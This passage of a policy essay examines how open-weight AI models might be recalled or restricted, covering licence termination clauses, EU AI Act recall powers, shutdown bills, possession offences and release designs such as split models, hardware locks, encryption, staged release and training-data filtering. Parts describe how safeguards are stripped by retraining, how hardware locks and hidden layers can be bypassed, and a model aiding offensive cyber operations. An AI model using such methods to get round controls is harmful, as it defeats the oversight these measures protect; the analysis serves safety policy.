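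Moonshot could use those agreements to make hosts promise to stop serving K3 on request. It could then withdraw the model even from companies that had done nothing wrong, and through them from their customers. It is not clear from the public licence whether Moonshot has asked for such a promise. A company needs no agreement if it runs K3 only for its own staff or only passes requests to other hosts.

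| Licence | When the developer can end it | What the user must then delete | Duty to update |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRAIL-M (Stable Diffusion 1.5) | Never, for copyright | Nothing | Reasonable efforts to use the latest version |
| Llama 4 | After a breach; also ends if the user sues over intellectual property | The Llama materials | None |
| Gemma terms (models before Gemma 4) | After a breach | All copies and derivatives | None now; reasonable efforts in 2024 |
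| Kimi K3 | No clause | Nothing | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Never, for copyright | Nothing | None |
| MIT | No clause | Nothing | None |

### Who could enforce a licence

A developer with the right to demand deletion still has to find the people who hold copies. Meta may know who registered to download Llama from its own site, but not who received a copy from someone who had registered.

To act against someone who holds a copy, the developer needs a legal claim. It could sue for breach of contract, but only if the holder accepted the terms. Meta and Google both treat using the model as acceptance, though a court might hesitate to agree if the holder got the file from a friend and never saw the terms. The developer could also sue for copyright infringement, but it is debatable whether anyone owns copyright in weights, as Meta's takedown notices for the first LLaMA showed. Meta and Google also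 require disputes to go to courts in California, and a holder in another country could ignore the judgment unless a local court agreed to enforce it.

The position is even less clear for licences like Stable Diffusion's, which require people who pass the model on to include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own terms. The lawyer Mitchell (2023), in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, asks who is supposed to enforce them. He imagines that BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass him online. The licence leaves it unclear whether he or BigScience could sue the stranger, or whether BigScience could sue the other company for failing to act.

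Mitchell compares this with a US lawsuit against the television maker Vizio. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit, bought Vizio televisions and argued that buyers could enforce the open-source licence on the software inside, although they had not written it. If courts accept that argument, people harmed by a model might be able to enforce its licence too. Mitchell suggests that a stronger licence could give them that right explicitly, and could require companies to enforce the terms against their own users and report suspected violations to the original developer.

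Those changes would help against misuse but not against a hazard in the model itself, because there would still be no breach to report.

Mitchell thinks a credible threat of a lawsuit can effectively deter people who have read the licence and could be found. But he points out that a developer who wins in court may get little more than a promise to stop, and that no licence can restore all the control a developer gives up by releasing a model. A recall clause would therefore work mainly on established companies, which are also the holders most likely to stop using a model voluntarily if the developer explains what is wrong.

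The Llama, Gemma, K3 and Stable Diffusion licences all require people to use the model lawfully. If a government banned the use of a hazardous model, anyone in that country who simply kept using it would be breaking the licence as well as the law. Meta or Google could then terminate the user's licence and demand deletion. Moonshot could also allege a breach, though its licence has no deletion clause. A developer's demand could add the threat of a lawsuit to the ban, but it would depend on a government acting first.

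### The EU's power to request a recall

The EU AI Act is unusual in mentioning the recall of a model. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model, usually its developer, to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". General-purpose models can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which would include Kimi K3 but not a small program that only detects explicit images.

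The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Moonshot had published K3's weights six days earlier. Before that release, when a restriction could still have kept the weights private, the Commission could ask questions but could not compel answers. For models on the EU market before August 2, 2025, such as Llama 4, developers have until August 2027 to meet their obligations.

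The Commission can enforce a "request" under Article 93 by fining a provider that does not comply. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, while a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, calls technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* and reserves recalls and fines for cases where dialogue is not enough. Article 93 also allows a structured dialogue before any request. If a provider whose model poses a systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. That is sensible for a closed model, which the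 developer can keep fixing, but people can continue downloading an open model's weights during the dialogue unless the developer suspends downloads first.

The office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. There seems to be no public case yet of the Commission requesting a recall.

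It is unclear what the provider of an open model would have to do if the Commission requested a withdrawal or recall. *Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines these terms only for AI systems, meaning complete products such as a chatbot, and not for the models inside them. Withdrawing a system means trying to prevent its supply on the market. Recalling a system means taking "any measure aiming to achieve" its return, its removal from service or the disabling of its use, once deployers have it.

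If the Commission applies the same definitions to models, a recall measure would need only to aim at getting copies returned or disabled. Moonshot might therefore satisfy a recall request for K3 by deleting the model's page, telling hosts to stop offering it and publishing a notice that asks everyone else to delete their files, even if most people ignored the notice. A stricter reading would require Moonshot to get the copies returned or disabled, which it could not do even if it were fined.

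The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A company running K3 for its customers would be a deployer, but a hobbyist with K3 on a home computer would not. The definition of recall therefore leaves out many of the private copies that are hardest to find.

European Commission guidance confirms that the Act applies to a provider in any country that places a model on the EU market, even if the model is free. Moonshot could still decide that leaving the European market was cheaper than complying. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, someone who alters a model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the alteration takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Few fine-tunes come near that, so the original developer would usually be the only provider the Commission could approach.

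With an Article 93 request, the Commission can make the developer stop supplying the model and may frighten European hosts into removing it, but the Article gives it no power over someone who already has a copy on their own disk.

### Shutdown duties in California and Congress

In 2024, California came close to requiring some AI developers to be able to shut down their models. Senate Bill 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the model's training and shutting down any copies or derivatives that the developer controlled.

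Wiener had narrowed the definition after open-source developers complained that they could not shut down a model on somebody else's computer. Under the narrower definition, Meta could have met the shutdown duty for an open model by being able to switch off its own servers, because copies that other people had downloaded would have been outside its control.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma say in *Untangling AI Openness* that open-weight frontier models could not have met other requirements in the bill, on safety certification and monitoring after release, because developers lose control of the copies. They count the bill among proposals that would in practice have prevented the open release of some advanced models, and say that lawmakers never proposed anything comparable for ordinary open-source software.

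The two readings are compatible. The shutdown clause would not have covered private copies, but the rest of the bill might have discouraged companies from letting people have them, since a duty that nobody can meet after release effectively restricts release.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut down their models, so as of December 2026 California has no such requirement for open or closed models.

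The "Kill Switch Act" proposed in 2026 does not clearly settle the question for open weights either. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) presents K3's release as making the bill more urgent but does not describe its terms. As with SB 1047, the effect on open models would depend on which copies the duty covers. A duty limited to copies the developer controls would not reach downloaded ones. If the duty covered every copy, no developer could publish an ordinary set of weights and still comply, so the bill would in effect ban open release of the models it applied to. Neither version would affect K3, which is already public.

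### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The US government showed in 2026 that it could quickly remove closed models. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5. Anthropic restored them on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, argues that the government now has a licensing system in practice, although the executive order on AI testing from the same month disclaims any licensing requirement.

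The order worked because the models were closed. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the government could still have told it to close the download page and stop selling access, and pressed American hosts to drop the models, but it could not have disabled private copies.

The legal basis would also have been weaker. Export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries or to foreign nationals. US rules generally do not apply to software that anyone can download without restriction, because foreigners can get it too. The Biden administration followed this logic in January 2025, when it placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would abandon those controls.

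The US government has tried to contain published software before. It investigated Philip Zimmermann for about three years after PGP, his message-encryption program, spread abroad over the internet. It dropped the case in 1996 without charging him, and people around the world kept using PGP. Nobel and colleagues mention strong encryption and DVD-copying tools as kinds of code that American authorities have considered prohibiting.

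In 2000, in Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes, a court barred the defendants from distributing a DVD-decryption program. They had argued that an order was pointless because copies were already all over the internet. The judge admitted that this troubled him, but he granted the order anyway, partly because refusing would have rewarded people for spreading such programs quickly. The order did not require anyone else to delete the program.

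An order against an open Fable 5 might have been worth making on similar grounds, to slow new downloads and warn other developers. But it would have affected nearly the opposite group of people from those affected in June. Law-abiding companies that rented the model would have lost it for 19 days, while anyone who had saved the weights, including whoever the government was worried about, would have kept using it.

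### Making possession a crime

In February 2025 the British government introduced the Crime and Policing Bill, which included a new offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence covers computer files as well as finished programs, so a set of weights can count if someone has made or adapted it for creating such images.

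Unlike the other approaches, a ban on possession reaches copies already downloaded. Anyone who has the file must delete it or risk prosecution, whatever the licence permits and whether or not the developer still exists. In some countries, it is legal to download a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion that an offender has trained on real abuse images, and a crime occurs only when the offender uses it, but the British offence covers possession of the file itself.

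The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two bans to the AI Act, one on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material and one on systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The banned practices had to stop by December 2, 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026). The bans cover supplying such a system and using one to produce the forbidden material, but not possessing one.

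A supplier breaks the EU bans by offering either a system whose purpose is to make the forbidden images, or a general system that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatedly produces such images without significant technical modification. The regulation's explanatory text lists cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering its output among possible safeguards. It also says that the corrections a developer should reasonably make after people get round the safeguards depend partly on how the developer distributes the system, including open-source release, so the EU accepts that the supplier of an open model cannot repair every copy.

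Someone who uses an unprotected image generator for landscapes does not break the EU ban, even if the supplier broke it by releasing the generator. The ban on use applies only to deployers, a category that excludes private individuals, but making abuse images may still be a crime under national law. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, says in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the bans address real harms but that lawmakers rushed them and bypassed the Act's procedure for adding prohibitions. It also objects that European companies may still export AI systems that the Act prohibits within the EU.

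The main argument for a possession offence is that police who find an abuse-image generator on a suspect's computer can act before the suspect has made any images, or after the suspect has deleted them. The offence also discourages people who are merely curious, and gives hosting platforms a clear reason to remove reported files. British law already has similar offences for other crimes. The Fraud Act 2006, for instance, makes it illegal to possess a program for use in fraud.

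Enforcement would be difficult because the police cannot search every home computer for weights, and few people would want them to. An adapter trained for abuse may take up only a few hundred megabytes, small enough for any memory stick, and its owner can rename or encrypt it. Officers would mostly find these files while investigating someone for another reason. Hashes would identify only exact copies of known files, so officers would have to test an altered file to see what it does.

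A possession offence is a weak way to recall copies, though it is more useful for prosecuting people the police have already caught. It may still reduce the number of copies, because some holders will delete the file rather than take even a small risk of prison. It has no effect on holders in countries without such a law.

Researchers worry that these laws could also block legitimate testing. Charities need to examine offenders' tools to learn what offenders can do, and developers need to check whether their own models can make abuse images. Before the British government acted, a company could not safely run that check, because any abuse images the model produced would be illegal. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised developers and child-protection organisations test models under safeguards. The EU regulation likewise does not prevent legitimate testing of whether a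 system complies with the ban, where national law provides a defence.

An authorisation scheme suits the Internet Watch Foundation and large AI companies. It works less well for an independent researcher who downloads a suspicious model to see what it is, and whose findings might lead a platform to remove it. Some people may also hold an illegal file unknowingly, especially if they download in bulk from uploaders who, like the Civitai archivists, disguise their files' names. The British offence of possessing indecent photographs of children has a defence for people who had not seen an image and had no reason to suspect what it was. An offence covering model weights needs a similar defence.

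Such laws are hardest to justify for models with mostly lawful uses. The British wording covers only things made or adapted for abuse, so it applies to the offender's fine-tune but not to Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself. Extending the offence to version 1.5 would have criminalised the many artists and software companies who had downloaded it for ordinary reasons. Some would have had it inside another program without knowing.

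The problem is worse for a model that is dangerous because it is capable. Kimi K3 can break into company networks because it is good at programming, which is what most of its users want from it. Since nobody made it for breaking into networks, a possession offence with the British wording would not cover it at all, though it might cover a variant that someone had advertised as "built for offensive cybersecurity".

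A government could instead ban possession with intent to commit a crime. Prosecutors would have to prove what a suspect planned to do, perhaps from messages or from requests saved on the computer. Lawful users could keep K3, so almost every copy would remain. A law meant to remove those copies would have to name the model and require everyone to delete it, including companies using it to find flaws in their own software. It would have to give people time to comply and probably offer permits to researchers. A government would also have to be confident that the danger outweighed the harm to law-abiding users, even though anyone could download a comparable model instead.

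## Release designs that avoid the need for a recall

Licences and laws affect few of the copies people already hold, so several proposals focus on what developers do before release. Under some, people could run most of a model themselves but would still need something only the developer can supply. Under others, developers would delay release until the model has been tested further, or keep dangerous knowledge out of it from the start.

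### Splitting a model between user and developer

A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each passing its results to the next. In the split deployment Casper described in his FAR.AI talk, the developer publishes some layers and keeps the others on its own server. The user's computer runs the published layers, sends the intermediate results to the server, and receives what it needs to finish the calculation.

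The developer revokes access by switching off the server. This would be a true recall because every downloaded copy, including those on USB sticks and in other countries, would then lack some of its layers.

The main drawback is delay. A language model writes one token at a time, and Casper and colleagues point out that the user's computer and the server have to communicate for each one. If every exchange took 50 milliseconds, communication alone would add 50 seconds to a 1,000-token answer. The user also needs a constant connection, and the developer has to keep paying for the server.

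Split designs can also expose users' data, although some researchers developed them to protect it by sending the server only intermediate results instead of the text. Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, reconstructed users' inputs from those results with high accuracy, even after adding noise to disguise them. Some layers leaked far more than others, so a developer could reduce the problem by splitting the model at a layer that leaks less.

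Revocation fails if users can replace the layers the developer withholds. Any layers that do the same job would suffice, and users could also distil a whole new model from the split one. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden portion of a model, and that it is poorly understood how the difficulty grows with the model's size or the share hidden. Hiding more layers presumably helps, but it also makes the release more like an ordinary closed model.

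### Locking the weights to approved hardware

*Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) describes locks meant to make a model hard to use on any chip its owner has not approved. "Soft" locks make the model slow or inaccurate on other chips. "Hard" locks scramble the weights, and only a chip with the right fingerprint, a number derived from its physical behaviour, can unscramble them.

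One fingerprint is the number of clock cycles a graphics chip takes to repeat a simple addition many times. It has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values, so an attacker could try them all. To slow this down, the researchers scrambled the weights so that a wrong guess still produces plausible-looking numbers, and the attacker has to run the model to check each guess. A stronger fingerprint uses the state of a chip's memory when it powers on, which can differ between two chips of the same type.

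The locks barely affect approved users, but the soft ones would hardly stop a criminal, because getting round them only roughly halved the speed of a language model with 2.7 billion weights. The researchers tested the hard locks only on a small image classifier.

Clifford and colleagues say that none of their locks provides security on its own, and that they did not design them to withstand someone with physical access to an approved chip. This limit is reasonable for a company worried about theft, but it is a serious weakness for a published model, because every legitimate user would have an approved chip, and a single user who copied the unscrambled weights could post them for everyone.

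A chip's fingerprint is permanent, so the developer also cannot use it to revoke access. Revoking access requires a key that the developer controls. *SeSeMI* (2024) describes such a system for cloud computing. The model's owner encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key service, which releases it only to an enclave, a sealed-off part of a processor, that is running approved software. The enclave decrypts and runs the model without exposing it to the computer's operator. A developer could revoke the model by having the service stop releasing the key, and each copy would stop working the next time it needed to request the key.

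*SecureInfer* (2025) reports that large language models often need too much memory and speed to run entirely inside an enclave. Newer chips such as Nvidia's H100 have built-in support for sealed-off computing, which may help, but users would still have to own or rent the right hardware. Casper and colleagues expect this requirement to shut out developers with less money, and think hardware locking could improve safety only in niche applications. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that nobody had yet demonstrated such methods on a frontier model.

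### Keeping the model encrypted while it computes

Building a permission check into the model itself might avoid the need for special hardware. *OML* (2024) sets the goal of a model that people could download freely but that would need the owner's authorisation for each use. The paper explains that this is difficult because a neural network is one continuous calculation, without the complicated branching code in which ordinary software can hide a licence check, and a user who sees all the weights can follow every step.

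Homomorphic encryption avoids this problem by keeping the weights hidden from users. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that, once decrypted, matches the result of the ordinary calculation. In the version Casper and colleagues discuss, the developer publishes an encrypted model, and only the developer can encrypt inputs for it. People can copy the files freely, but they must send each request to the developer for encryption before the model can process it. To revoke access, the developer stops encrypting requests.

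The difficulty is that computing on encrypted data is slow. *Fortytwo* (2025) reports that a miniature image classifier takes seconds to minutes to process one encrypted picture, but microseconds if the picture is unencrypted. *Comparison of Fully Homomorphic Encryption and Garbled Circuit Techniques* (2025) cites delays of about 11 seconds for a three-layer network that reads handwritten digits and 200 seconds for a deeper one that classifies small photographs. Language models are vastly larger than these classifiers, but even at 200 seconds per token, a 1,000-token answer would take more than two days.

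Casper and colleagues conclude that current encryption systems are practical only for models with tens of millions of weights. gpt-oss-120b is more than 2,000 times the size of a model with 50 million weights, and Kimi K3 is 56,000 times the size. Encryption also would not prevent distillation.

Casper and colleagues also point out that split, locked and encrypted releases are not open-weight releases in the ordinary sense, because users cannot run the whole model independently. They consider these designs only as possible steps toward full release. A developer that uses them this way can revoke access only until it publishes the complete weights.

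### Staged and tiered release

In a staged release, the developer widens access gradually, for example from its own testers to selected partners, then to paying customers, and finally to anyone who wants the weights. At each stage it can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. The earlier stages are useful only if the developer is prepared to stop before the final one. Moonshot showed no sign of considering this during the eleven days before it published K3.

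Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected security partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which later wrote the risk framework with Z.AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

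The company had good reason to hesitate before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3. The model scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, according to model documentation cited in KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The weights still went up on Hugging Face on August 28. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's practice of requiring organisations to register for the models most capable of exploiting security flaws.

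The extra safeguards probably did little to stop determined attackers, since altered copies without them were on Hugging Face by October. Early access for defenders can have more lasting value, because a fixed flaw stays fixed whatever happens to the weights. Z.AI said on the day of the announcement that its models had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Two weeks is a short time for that many projects to fix them.

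Vetted partners are also the people least likely to misuse a model, so a first stage without incidents is weak evidence of what strangers will do later. Casper and colleagues mention that the developer can learn more by letting customers retrain a model it still hosts, without restricting their training data, and watching for the kinds of misuse that open weights would allow. The developer can still close the service if it finds something alarming.

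In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose basing such restrictions on a model's risk instead of on each company's preference. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a frontier model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with checked credentials could download the weights, much as they apply for access to medical data from the UK Biobank. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers, and most of the world would then have no access to them.

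The restricted download is the weakest tier because the weights can leak, as those of the first LLaMA did. Medical databases can leak too, but leaked patient records do not give their holder the capabilities that a leaked model does. For a dangerous model, the sandbox is safer because the developer can shut the sandbox down.

### What evidence would halt a release

*Beyond the Binary* leaves the thresholds to government AI safety institutes working with specialists in fields such as biosecurity. The institutes would ask for a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a model meets a defined standard. The paper does not specify which test results would move a model from one tier to another.

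Tse and colleagues come closer to a stopping rule. They sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights, because the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for uncensored and maliciously retrained variants.
- **Yellow:** the developer restricts or stages the release, for instance by selling access while it decides about the weights.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release because the model has crossed a "red line" in an area such as cyberattacks, biological threats or large-scale manipulation.

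They expect open models to reach a given zone at a lower capability level than closed ones, because nobody can add controls later. The developer therefore has to test what a well-resourced attacker could turn the model into, by retraining it for harm, editing its weights and merging it with other models. The developer should also compare the results with what existing tools already offer, and repeat the affected tests after any significant change to the training data, the model's tools or the planned form of release.

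Under this scheme, the developer should not release a model if testers can remove its refusals in a few steps and the retrained version gives serious help with a biological weapon that no available tool gives. This applies even if the model behaves well as published.

Less extreme results are harder to judge. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgment of how people will deploy the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could absorb the harm. Two honest reviewers could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests. GLM-5.3's score on exploiting software flaws more than doubled from one version to the next, which delayed the release of its weights by two weeks but did not prevent it.

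Often the evidence doesn't exist. When Casper and colleagues wrote, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight release they knew of whose developer had reported retraining the model to be harmful, as a test, before publication. A developer could announce in advance which test result would stop the release, as with criteria for withdrawal, and let an outside body run the test.

### Leaving hazardous material out of training

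A developer can also try to avoid the need for a recall by removing dangerous subjects from a model's training data. UK AISI, which counts data curation among the most important measures, worked with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford to test this. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text, using filtered versions of the text for some of them.

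The filter had two stages:

1. A computer searched each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", which another language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need any further check.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated whether each one contained hazardous biology or harmless material that happened to use the same words.

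The classifier makes the filter more precise. In the final phase of training, the blocklist alone removed 9.4% of documents, while the two stages together removed 5.0%. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips and used less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model.

The researchers tested the models on a published set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless biology related to weapons, and did not test whether the models could help someone make a weapon. After discovering that a model could score 46% just by choosing the longest answer, they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also tested the models without showing them the choices. The filtered models did no better than chance in that harder format. Filtering had no visible effect on their other abilities.

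The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazard-related papers. The protection still held after 10,000 steps, more than ten times as many as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Retraining on ordinary encyclopedia text did not weaken the protection either, although it quickly undid the safeguards added after training.

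That is a large relative improvement, but the attack took only 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that a capable attacker could train for longer. They think good training material would be harder to obtain, since the question set and its papers cost more than $200,000 to assemble. They also ran the attacks themselves, and a cleverer attacker might need fewer steps.

A filtered model can still use hazardous text that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when they could read the relevant abstract. Adding a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but none of the defences they tested worked when the researchers combined the abstracts with retraining.

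This matters less if the user could have found and understood the same text without help. But a model may also combine sources that a novice could not. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and that nobody had directly tested whether large models that know a subject also search it better than those that don't.

Filtering also suits some hazards better than others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which don't depend on specialized knowledge. Hacking is hard to filter out because it overlaps with ordinary programming and with defending computers. Moonshot cut material from K3.1 Pro's training data, for example, but the model kept most of its skill at writing exploits.

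It is also uncertain how well the result carries over to other models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that filtering reduces the unwanted ability more in larger language models, but only up to 1.8 billion weights. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data. Other researchers then retrained it on those genomes and improved some of its potentially dangerous abilities.

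### What these measures cost in openness

The main objection to cautious release is that it removes the benefits of open models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of "digital feudalism", in which everyone rents essential technology from a few companies. It argues that the evidence of catastrophic risk is too weak to justify giving up the inspection, adaptation and privacy that open models allow.

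The objection applies to some designs much more than others.

| Design | Can it run offline? | Can outsiders inspect the weights? | Can users keep their data private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split model | No | Only the published layers | Not reliably |
| Enclave with a key service | Only until it needs the key again | No | Yes, on their own hardware |
| Encrypted model | No | No | Not from a developer that encrypts their requests |
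| Staged release | After the last stage | After the last stage | After the last stage |
| Filtered training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A filtered model keeps all three benefits, but it may know too little virology for a vaccine researcher. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that developers of closed models address this by giving the public a filtered version and trusted users the full one. The developer of an open model could do the same by publishing the filtered weights and keeping the full version on its server.

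The main drawback of staged release is delay. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that a single major misuse could turn the public against open models and end openness altogether. If they are right, people who value open models also have a reason to accept some delay. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* calls safe open models public goods and supports staged releases because publication is irreversible.

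The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. The AI Frontiers essay would accept a requirement for outside testing before release, if necessary. They disagree about what to do when the tests are inconclusive. The essay would allow publication unless there is good evidence of unacceptable risk, while Özcan and colleagues would allow it only with credible evidence that the developer can manage the risk.

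A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth *b* for each month it is available, and that there is a probability *p* that it is hazardous enough to cause harm *H*. If it is hazardous, there is a probability *q* that further tests will reveal this and that the developer will then hold the model back. Leaving aside any time the delay gives defenders, waiting *t* months is worthwhile if

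p × q × H > b × t.

With a monthly benefit of 1, a harm of 1,000, a 1% chance of hazard and a 50% chance that testing prevents the harm, the left side is 5, which would justify a delay of up to five months. The AI Frontiers essay in effect argues that *p* and *H* are too speculative to support such a delay, while Özcan and colleagues include the possible end of openness in *H*. But if the developer will publish on a fixed date whatever the tests find, *q* is zero and the delay prevents no harm, however large *p* and *H* are.
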